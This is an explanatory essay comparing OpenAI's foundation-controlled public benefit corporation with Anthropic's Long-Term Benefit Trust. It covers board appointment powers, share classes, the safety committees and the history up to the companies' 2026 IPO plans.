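# OpenAI's Foundation-Controlled Company and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Compared

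## The two companies and the legal terms the comparison needs

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021, makes Claude. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns. Both have also given a body outside their ordinary stockholders the power to choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a nonprofit, appoints the whole board of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

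Both arrangements respond to a possible conflict between profit and mission. Building frontier models costs so much that developers need outside investors, who expect a return. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Each company also tells the public that it exists for the benefit of humanity. Profit and mission may well align most of the time, as Anthropic maintains, but they conflict when, for example, a model is ready to sell and its safety is still in doubt. A promise about what the company will do in that situation means little unless someone other than the investors can enforce it.

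### Charters, shares and directors

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state. The charter sets the company's purpose, the classes of stock it may issue and the rights of each class. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law supplies any rules their charters leave out.

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote, chiefly in the election of directors, and an economic right. The economic right is a claim on dividends and on whatever remains if the owners sell the company or wind it up. The two usually come together, so whoever has invested the most money has the most say. A company can separate them by creating several classes of stock in its charter, and both designs depend on this.

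Anthropic uses several classes of stock to separate voting rights from economic rights. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Class A stock is conventional, with one vote per share and full economic rights. Class N stock has the same economic rights but generally no vote, and its holders are mainly strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google. Class T stock lets the Trust elect and remove most of the directors but earns it nothing. Two classes that date from the share sale, Class F for the co-founders and Class E for other employees, also carry votes but no economic rights.

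OpenAI also uses the label Class N, but for special shares that give the Foundation control of the board by letting it appoint directors. Anthropic's Class N stock generally has no vote.

Stockholders choose the directors, who hire, oversee and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company and hires everyone else. Normally the chief executive also decides whether to release a product, and stockholders influence that decision only through their choice of directors.

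When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it listed what ties an ordinary board to its stockholders. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, which are the obligations the law places on people who manage what belongs to others. For directors, these are essentially the duty of care, which means becoming properly informed before deciding, and the duty of loyalty, which means putting the company ahead of private interests. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises. Each of these arrangements gives directors a reason to favor stockholders' financial interests.

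A director owes fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, no matter who appointed the director. So neither the Foundation nor the Trust can dictate a director's vote on a particular model. Their influence comes from deciding who joins the board and who leaves it.

### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Lawyers have long argued over whether the directors of an ordinary company may favor customers, workers or the general public at the stockholders' expense. The PBC form settles that argument for companies that adopt it. Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance three things:

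1. the pecuniary (that is, financial) interests of the stockholders;
2. the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
3. the specific public benefit that the company has written into its charter.

Anthropic's charter commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's chair (Taylor, 2025), states that OpenAI Group and the Foundation share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of work.

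The duty requires a board to consider the mission alongside the other two interests, but it does not rank the three or give them weights. Suppose a company's safety staff want three more months to test a model, and the delay would hand a large market to a competitor. The board could meet its duty by considering the risk to the public, the loss to stockholders and the stated purpose, and then deciding to wait. It could also meet its duty by considering the same three things and deciding to launch, perhaps because it reasons that a company without revenue cannot pursue any mission.

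A second gap, which Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, is that the PBC form lets directors lawfully consider the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public or change their incentives. Stockholders still hold the power to elect, remove and sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with the company over prices and terms, but someone harmed by a model who never bought anything from its maker has no such leverage. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument because it was explaining why it had added a trust to the PBC form, but the legal point does not depend on the trust and applies equally to OpenAI Group.

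If investors elected a PBC's entire board, the company would therefore keep its mission only as long as they wanted it to. OpenAI instead gave the vote for directors to a nonprofit corporation, and Anthropic gave most of it to a purpose trust, which is a quite different kind of legal body.

### A nonprofit corporation and a purpose trust

A nonprofit corporation has a charter and a board, much as a business does, but it has no stockholders or other owners. It must spend any surplus on the purpose in its charter and may not pay it out to the people who run it. It may own shares in a business, or even control one. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders to watch over its board, state attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its structure in that role.

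The Foundation is a nonprofit whose equity in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion when Taylor wrote in October 2025, with a right to more if the company reached a valuation milestone. He presented this stake as a strength because the better the business does, the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. The stake also gives the Foundation, which controls the company, a financial reason to want the business to grow.

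A trust is an older and simpler device in which someone gives property to trustees, who must use it as the trust's terms require. Normally the terms name beneficiaries, such as a couple's grandchildren, who can take the trustees to court if they think the trustees are misbehaving. A purpose trust names a goal instead. This makes it suitable for a mission like Anthropic's, but it also means that there are no beneficiaries to sue the trustees.

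The lawyers who designed the Trust used a Delaware statute for such trusts. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, the document that governs the Trust, and so can any group of its stockholders that has owned a large enough part of the company for long enough, but members of the public cannot. The three lawyers were Anthropic's outside counsel, so their article describes the design from the inside rather than assessing it.

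Like the company, the trustees must balance profit with Anthropic's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, and they must use their powers to see that Anthropic does so. Morley and colleagues describe five voting trustees and an administrative trustee in Delaware, whose limited role is to keep the Trust under that state's law and courts. The trustees hold very little property. In 2023 they held a small number of Class T shares with a very small financial claim, and since the share sale Class T has carried no economic rights. The Foundation, by comparison, has a fortune and runs a grant program in addition to controlling a company.

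### From the 2015 nonprofit to the 2026 share sale

OpenAI began in 2015 solely as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business that investors could put money into and the nonprofit controlled. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, and they had the idea of an outside check on the company early on. The documents for its first large investment round, that same year, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was to elect its first director in 2023.

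By then Anthropic had turned the committee into the Trust. It amended its charter at the close of a later funding round to create the Class T stock. The Trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company hit fundraising targets. Anthropic said that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event, and called the structure an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others. In November of the same year, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

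OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a reorganization of its ownership, on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received its present equity stake. OpenAI had held talks with the two attorneys general for nearly a year. The day before completion, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general (the California memorandum) setting out the conditions on which he would not object to the recapitalization.

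Both companies then moved toward an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Anthropic disclosed its plans on 1 June 2026. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales. A confidential filing lets officials review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that Altman had already called an IPO the "most likely path" for a company that needed so much capital, and that the conversion to a PBC had helped remove obstacles to an offering.

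Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI has not gone public. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, telling *Fortune* that "everything happening with safety" made it an ill-advised moment. The most recent report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), published on 1 December, says the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It also says OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion privately in the meantime, after investor interest fell short of an earlier target. EconoTimes names no source for these claims, so the date is best treated as provisional.

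### The two designs in December 2026

Anthropic's IPO changed how the company is governed. Descriptions from before October 2026, including Anthropic's own from 2023, leave out the founder and employee share classes and often give an outdated board size. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts seven directors. The Trust can appoint and remove four of them, and the founders control the vote on the other three.

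*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, recorded that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant on 7 October, shortly before the prospectus appeared. On that day the Trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. The prospectus wording allows for this because it describes the Trust-elected directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which includes vacant seats.

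The rules for an override, meaning a change to the outside body's powers or choices without its consent, are harder to determine at both companies. In 2023 a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could alter the Trust over the trustees' objections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and the employees, acting together, can now overrule the Trust. For OpenAI, Stokel-Walker reports that the California memorandum confirms the Foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. That does not establish whether the charter protects this authority against a vote of the other stockholders.

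| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation | The Trust appoints a majority; stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the vote in the hands of the co-founders' company |
| How many | All | The Trust: four of seven seats. Stockholders: three |
| Through which stock | OpenAI's Class N stock | The Trust: one share of Class T stock. Stockholders: Class A and Class F stock |
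| Financial stake of the outside body | 26% of the equity | None |
| Who can override | Depends on OpenAI Group's charter; the California memorandum leaves appointment and removal with the Foundation | Co-founders and employees acting together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

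## The case for control by a nonprofit foundation

The Foundation nearly lost control of the business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the company while the nonprofit spent its money on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025), Delaware's officials seldom intervene in corporate charters, and usually do so in cases involving nonprofit hospitals.

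The terms appear in two official documents, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the "California memorandum") and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the second, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed the commitments she had secured.

### Why a charity should choose the directors

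OpenAI's *Our structure* calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The argument for that claim starts with the duties of the Foundation's directors. The Foundation has no investors. Under the California memorandum, its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, and must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". A director who backed a candidate for OpenAI Group's board purely to raise the share price would breach a legal duty. The Delaware Department of Justice adds that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

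The power has also covered every seat since OpenAI Group was created. Unlike Anthropic, whose Trust gained its majority in stages, OpenAI Group never had a period when investors chose most of the board.

OpenAI's executives also have a practical argument, based on the need for capital. At an OpenAI event in the week of the recapitalization, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, described access to computing power as the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI. He said that raising the money for it could decide whether a company drives the technology or is "just one of the companies doing so". On this view, a charity that wants to influence how advanced AI turns out needs a company at the frontier, and such a company needs investors. Control through the Foundation lets OpenAI take investors' money without letting them choose the board.

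Jennings's aims in the negotiation were to keep financial interests from diluting the public safety mission, preserve the nonprofit's control and get the nonprofit fair terms. She described the resulting structure as one that "requires primacy for safety and security". She was praising a deal she had negotiated herself, but anyone can check her description against the written terms.

### How the Foundation appoints and removes directors

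OpenAI Group's charter creates a special class of common stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. The Foundation's board chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and the Foundation uses its Class N rights to appoint them. Other stockholders have no say in the choice. The California memorandum restricts whom the Foundation may pick by requiring a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have a relationship that OpenAI Group's board thinks could compromise their judgment.

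Removal also takes a vote of the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this is much simpler than organizing a vote of stockholders. A former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups signed the statement.

The official texts describe the two powers in slightly different words. In the table, "NFP" means the nonprofit, now the Foundation, and "PBC" means OpenAI Group.

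| | Appointing directors | Removing directors |
|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | "the sole power and authority" of the NFP's board "to appoint" | "the power and authority of the NFP Board to remove PBC Board members" |
| Delaware Department of Justice | "the sole power and authority to appoint members of the PBC Board" | "the power to remove those Directors" |
| OpenAI | "appoints all members of the board" | "can replace directors at any time" |

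Both attorneys general used the word "sole" for the Foundation's power to appoint directors but not for its power to remove them. This matches the charter as Not For Private Gain reads it, since a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, within limits. Only the Foundation can fill the vacant seats, but a director who wants to stay on the board still has to keep the confidence of more than one group. OpenAI's own wording is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that only the Foundation can remove directors.

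The Foundation's control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. Its 26% stake is ordinary stock, which it holds in addition to Class N. Under the California memorandum, control lasts "so long as the NFP holds Class N Common Stock", and the Foundation's board decides whether to give that stock up. The Foundation would still appoint all the directors if it sold every ordinary share to pay for grants, or if new share sales shrank its stake from 26% to 5%.

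Bracy and Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn that investors in an IPO would be buying into a company whose controlling body might have no financial stake in it. To a defender of the design, this is an advantage, because OpenAI can keep selling shares to cover its costs without weakening the Foundation's control of the board.

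### The mission clause and the safety rule

Choosing directors would achieve less if those directors had only the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's board. The attorneys general therefore also negotiated over the duties OpenAI Group's charter imposes on directors. The company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, and Article III of the charter states that mission as the public benefit the company exists to pursue.

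The "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles on the company's website, separate from its corporate charter, the certificate of incorporation. Under Jennings's terms, OpenAI Group is to use those principles to carry out its mission. One of them is a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed promise but pointed out that it would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

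When OpenAI Group's directors deal with safety and security, the certificate allows them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The California memorandum ties this rule to Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a charter to modify a board's usual authority to manage the company.

In the earlier case of a safety team that wants three more months of testing, an ordinary PBC board is allowed to let the lost sales tip the decision toward launching. OpenAI Group's board is not allowed to consider the stockholders' loss and must decide whether launching or waiting would do more for the mission.

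However, the rule does not require the board to wait. A director could argue in good faith that a delay would give the lead to a less careful competitor, or that the company needs the revenue for safety research. The rule permits these arguments because they are about the mission. It excludes only stockholder returns as a reason in their own right. An outsider would often struggle to tell a real argument about the mission from a commercial one made in the same terms, especially at a company that believes its mission and commercial success advance together.

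The rule also applies only to decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to decisions by OpenAI Group's board on the same matters. Pricing, acquisitions and most other business fall under ordinary PBC balancing. So does lobbying, and Not For Private Gain regretted that omission because commercial interests and the mission can conflict there too. According to Bracy, the charter does not define "safety and security decisions". If OpenAI Group wanted to launch an AI companion for teenagers, someone would first have to decide whether that was a safety question or a product question, and the answer would determine whether directors could consider financial interests.

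Before the October 2025 recapitalization, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit business required it to put the mission first in every decision. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of the new PBC, OpenAI Group, would have no such duty unless its certificate of incorporation changed the default. The certificate made that change only for safety and security. OpenAI Group's directors therefore have a stricter duty than those of an ordinary PBC, but a narrower one than the for-profit business had before.

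### The Safety and Security Committee

Carrier Management (2024) reported that OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board on safety and security. That September, the company turned it into an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay launches, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* in The Verge.

The attorneys general placed the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation. It is a committee of the Foundation's board and reports to that board, so OpenAI Group's management cannot disband it or choose its members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the directors receive.

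The committee belongs to the Foundation, which is a separate corporation from OpenAI Group, the owner of the models. It therefore has no inherent legal authority over OpenAI Group's employees. To address this, the California memorandum requires a contract between the two corporations that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Bonta's office must receive a copy of the contract.

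The committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and its strongest measure is "halting the release of models or AI systems". It can halt a release even when a model has passed the company's own tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes those tests, which sort models into tiers of risk. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Staff estimate the risk that would remain after safeguards, and the company may release the model if they judge that risk acceptable.

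The committee has a smaller part in the routine process. Company staff carry out the risk assessments, and under the framework, material changes to its text go to the committee "for oversight". To examine a model independently, the committee's members would need people and access. The California memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable use of OpenAI Group's staff, research and models free of charge. If the two corporations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

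The full extent of the committee's authority is not public. The Foundation's board set it out in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish it. The memorandum quotes part of the resolution and preserves existing practice, but few people outside OpenAI know what that practice was.

### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI Group has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Staff test it, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, advises that the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Management sets a release date, but the committee reviews the same evidence and disagrees.

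1. **The committee orders a halt.** It does not need management's agreement, and its members may consider only the mission. Management cannot defeat the order by showing that the model passed the company's tests.

2. **Management objects.** It can present new results, offer stronger safeguards or propose a release to a small group of customers. The committee may accept one of these or keep the halt in place. If management released the model anyway, OpenAI Group would breach its contract with the Foundation.

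3. **Management looks for someone to overrule the committee.** The California memorandum contains no appeal procedure, and OpenAI Group's board has no authority over a Foundation committee. The natural place to turn is the Foundation's full board, where the chief executive, Sam Altman, has a seat. That board could presumably replace the committee's members or narrow its powers. It would have to give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to those powers, and its directors would owe their duty to the mission as they voted.

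4. **OpenAI Group defies the halt.** If its board sides with management and the release goes ahead, the Foundation can use its power over directors. The Foundation's board votes to remove those who supported the release and appoints others in their place.

5. **The new board deals with the chief executive.** The Foundation cannot dismiss him itself. Evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarizes, indicates that dismissal now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. Before October 2025 it took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board.

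The board that OpenAI listed after the recapitalization had six nonemployee directors, so under the two-thirds rule, dismissing the chief executive would take four votes. If three of the six supported the chief executive, the Foundation would need to replace at least one of them before the others could act.

In this example the committee's order stops the release, and the Foundation would need to use its power to replace directors only if OpenAI Group disobeyed. Directors who know that the Foundation can remove them have a reason to comply long before that point. That threat is weaker than the Foundation's formal power suggests, because nearly the same people sit on both boards and would be voting on whether to remove themselves or close colleagues.

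### Control through the choice of people

Outside safety and security, the Foundation governs OpenAI Group by choosing its board, though certain major transactions and charter changes also need the Foundation's consent. It does not set prices, approve budgets or choose research projects. Not For Private Gain calls this a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit had management-level control. OpenAI also once promised that artificial general intelligence would be "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The Foundation now has no separate right over such technology and would have to rely on the safety and security committee and its choice of directors.

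OpenAI describes the Foundation's control as the power to appoint and replace directors. Most Foundation directors sit on both boards, which OpenAI says is "to avoid fragmented governance". There is a reasonable argument for limiting the Foundation's control in this way. If the Foundation made product decisions itself, OpenAI would have two managements, and neither would be clearly responsible when something went wrong. But the Foundation's control then depends heavily on which directors it chooses.

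When the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026, it similarly said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and he attends OpenAI Group's board as a nonvoting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he asked others to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

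## The case for a separate trust that elects most of the board

Christiano had already served on Anthropic's counterpart to the Foundation's board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He was one of its five founding trustees in 2023 and left the following April. The Trust owns almost nothing and has no safety committee of its own. Its power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect most of Anthropic's directors.

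### The argument from incentives

Anthropic's 2023 case for the Trust starts with externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people outside it, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbors breathe. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less the public can rely on ordinary corporate governance. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, ranging from enormous gains in health to "fundamental threats to humanity". Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, but Anthropic thought they had not caught up with AI.

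The PBC form alone leaves directors answerable only to stockholders, so Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder" that votes for directors and has no financial reason to favor profit. Most directors would then answer to both the Trust and the other stockholders, which would give them a reason to balance the interests of the two. The board would still make the large decisions.

Investors kept some power under this design. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, which takes investors' money. When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it also created a board seat for the investors in that funding round and later ones. The supermajority override gave investors a last resort if the trustees misused their power.

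The investors' seat no longer exists in that form. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, that stockholders now fill the three seats outside the Trust's control by general vote. IPO investors can vote for those directors but cannot elect one against the founders' wishes.

The argument about disinterested trustees has held up better. Trustees own no equity and take no share of profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. They also aren't directors themselves, so none of them would have to vote on their own removal from the board, as most of the Foundation's directors might.

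### Why the lawyers used a purpose trust

A trust can keep holding the Class T stock as trustees come and go, and the trustees must use the stock for the trust's stated purposes. If Anthropic had instead given it to a few respected individuals, control of the board would have depended on their health, finances and heirs.

Humanity is too large and vague a group to be the beneficiary of an ordinary trust, so the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust chose a purpose trust. Its purpose includes balancing the public benefit with stockholders' interests, so trustees who ignored those interests altogether would be misusing their powers. The Foundation's directors don't have to consider investors in this way, which gives them a stricter duty to the mission than Anthropic's trustees have. But the trustees have less to gain from neglecting the mission.

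### What Class T stock lets trustees do

Class T stock can elect and remove the Trust-elected directors but otherwise has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The power over those directors belongs to the class as a whole, so the number of shares makes no difference. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when a charter amendment combined them into one.

Anthropic's prospectus qualifies this power, stating that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. Zinner reports that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. Four of seven is the smallest possible majority, so if that approval were refused, the trustees could fill only three seats, too few for a majority, until the two sides agreed on a candidate. A few weeks before the prospectus appeared, loops had noticed that the charter refers to an unpublished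 "Voting Agreement" and warned that it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some corporate actions, which Anthropic described in 2023 as those that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, gives an example from the charter, which the blog obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2% but admitted not knowing how much that would burden the company.

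According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 also required Anthropic to give notice before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice could matter a great deal, because a company that transfers a powerful model may be unable to get it back. It is presumably meant to let the Trust act through its directors.

This is less direct than a veto. Under the known notice provisions, trustees who object to a transfer have to persuade the board to block it or replace directors who refuse, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Five days is long enough to call every director but probably too short to find new ones, since the Trust has usually taken many months to fill a seat.

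Under an agreement with the company, trustees may also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. OpenAI's terms favor the Foundation more than Anthropic's favor the Trust, because the Foundation's board decides what counts as reasonable use of OpenAI Group's staff and models.

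### How trustees choose their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, sitting trustees have chosen new ones, an arrangement that Morley and colleagues compare to a hospital board. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers reconsider them often. According to Zinner, trustees make appointments by majority vote and can renew terms without limit.

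The one-year term constrains individual trustees more than the Trust as a whole. A trustee who loses the support of most colleagues can lose the seat within a year. But if the views of all five shifted in the same way, they could keep reappointing one another.

Anthropic has a say in the appointment of trustees but, as far as the published terms show, no veto. In 2023, trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The final prospectus requires advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, her membership depends on an exemption from Nasdaq's rules, which normally require such a committee to be independent. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

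The trustees have in practice replaced most of the people Anthropic chose. Two of the original trustees left, one in December 2023 and another in April 2024. Anthropic (2026) announced in January 2026 that two more had finished their terms, which left only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, from the original group. Fellow trustees chose all the other current trustees.

Turnover has also changed what the trustees know. Part of the 2023 argument was that their expertise would help the board, and Anthropic listed AI safety first among their fields. When it later announced the appointment of the economist Ben Bernanke, it described the trustees' combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. A Harvard astrophysicist joined days before the IPO filing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues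 to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need to know how to evaluate a model, but they do need to recognize candidates who know how, or who will listen to people who do.

### The phase-in, seat by seat

The Trust gained its board seats in three steps. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter's rule for the last step, which would give the Trust the right to elect a majority of the board on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

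The funding trigger came first and gave the Trust the right to elect a majority of the board about two and a half years earlier than it otherwise would have. The final step took effect in November 2024, which implies that the board recorded the $6 billion around March of that year.

Filling the seats took much longer. In February 2026, before the Trust had a majority, a new charter set the board at seven seats and gave the Trust four of them.

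| The Trust's entitlement | When the right arose | When the Trust filled the additional seat | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023, with an election planned for September | May 2024 | Eight months after the planned date |
| Two of five | July 2024 | May 2025 | Ten months |
| Three of five | November 2024 | February 2026 | Fifteen months |
| Four of seven | February 2026 | April 2026 | Two months |

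The third appointment appears to have been Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement did not say the Trust had chosen him, but loops inferred this by eliminating the other seats. The fourth was Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When the Trust appointed him, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

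For about 17 months, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not done so. It reached a majority a year before the 2027 deadline, so Anthropic kept its public promise. But anyone who inferred from the charter in 2025 that the Trust had already chosen most of the directors would have been wrong.

The majority was also brief, because one of the four directors resigned in May 2026.

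Neither the company nor the trustees have fully explained the pace of the elections. AI Lab Watch asked in 2024 why the first one had come so late. The trustees may have taken time to search carefully, since suitable directors must understand the business and have no conflicts of interest with it. Vacancies among the trustees may also have slowed them. For some time in 2024, the Trust had three trustees instead of five, because it had not replaced the first two to leave.

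### What waiting gained, and what came first

Anthropic gave two reasons for introducing the Trust's power gradually. It wanted time to adjust an untested structure. It also supposed that a young company works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, while a mature one has larger effects on society and needs more checks.

The second reason fits the funding trigger well. Money raised is a crude measure of a company's importance, but it tracked Anthropic's growth far better than a fixed date would have. The same reasoning makes the delay after November 2024 harder to defend, because Anthropic had by then passed its own test of maturity and kept growing while the Trust's seats remained unused. Its expected valuation was $1.5 trillion by the time of the IPO filing.

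On course correction, Anthropic called the Trust "a considered hypothesis" and described its own leaders as "empiricists" who wanted to see how it worked. When the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, it had elected one director, who had served for about six months. Even an excellent record from him would be little evidence of how a Trust-elected majority would behave in a conflict between safety and revenue.

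Waiting had some plausible benefits. The trustees had time to learn about the company before they controlled its board, and investors could watch them make a few appointments before committing more money. It is uncertain how much the second benefit mattered, because OpenAI also raised enormous sums, and its investors accepted a nonprofit with power over the whole board from the day OpenAI Group was formed.

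Meanwhile, important decisions went ahead without a Trust-elected majority, including one about the board's own voting rules. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either the investors' director or 61% of all directors to approve certain matters, which were listed in a confidential agreement. Three Trust-elected directors on a board of five would have made up only 60%, so they would have needed the approval of the investors' director or one more vote. The provision was no longer in the charter by October 2026, so it does not limit the Trust today. But it would have weakened the majority that Anthropic had promised, and outsiders could not tell on which matters.

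Before Trust-elected directors made up a majority of the board, the February 2026 charter raised the number needed for a majority from three to four, so the Trust had to make another appointment to reach it.

Anthropic disclosed its IPO plans on 1 June, at most two months after the Trust's directors became a majority of the board and just after the May resignation ended that majority. Companies usually prepare for an IPO for much longer than that, so some of the groundwork was probably done under the earlier board. The Trust had still not filled the empty seat in early October, when the prospectus was almost ready.

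### What trustees cannot do

In 2023 Anthropic wanted the Trust to concentrate on extreme events. Its example was making sure that leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by foreign governments, rather than put being first to market above everything else. It did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy", where it saw little conflict between profit and the public good.

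According to the IPO filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot set a budget, order a test, dismiss the chief executive or delay a product. Anthropic describes them as advising the board and management on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society, but management is free to disagree.

The board oversees safety directly and has a safety and risk committee. According to the Reuters report, the committee's two members are Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the Trust elected both of them and can remove both, which gives the trustees a closer connection to safety oversight than their formal powers suggest.

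Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, Anthropic's is a committee of the company's own board. A Delaware board may give such a committee many of its powers or limit it to reviewing and advising, and the board can ordinarily change that choice later.

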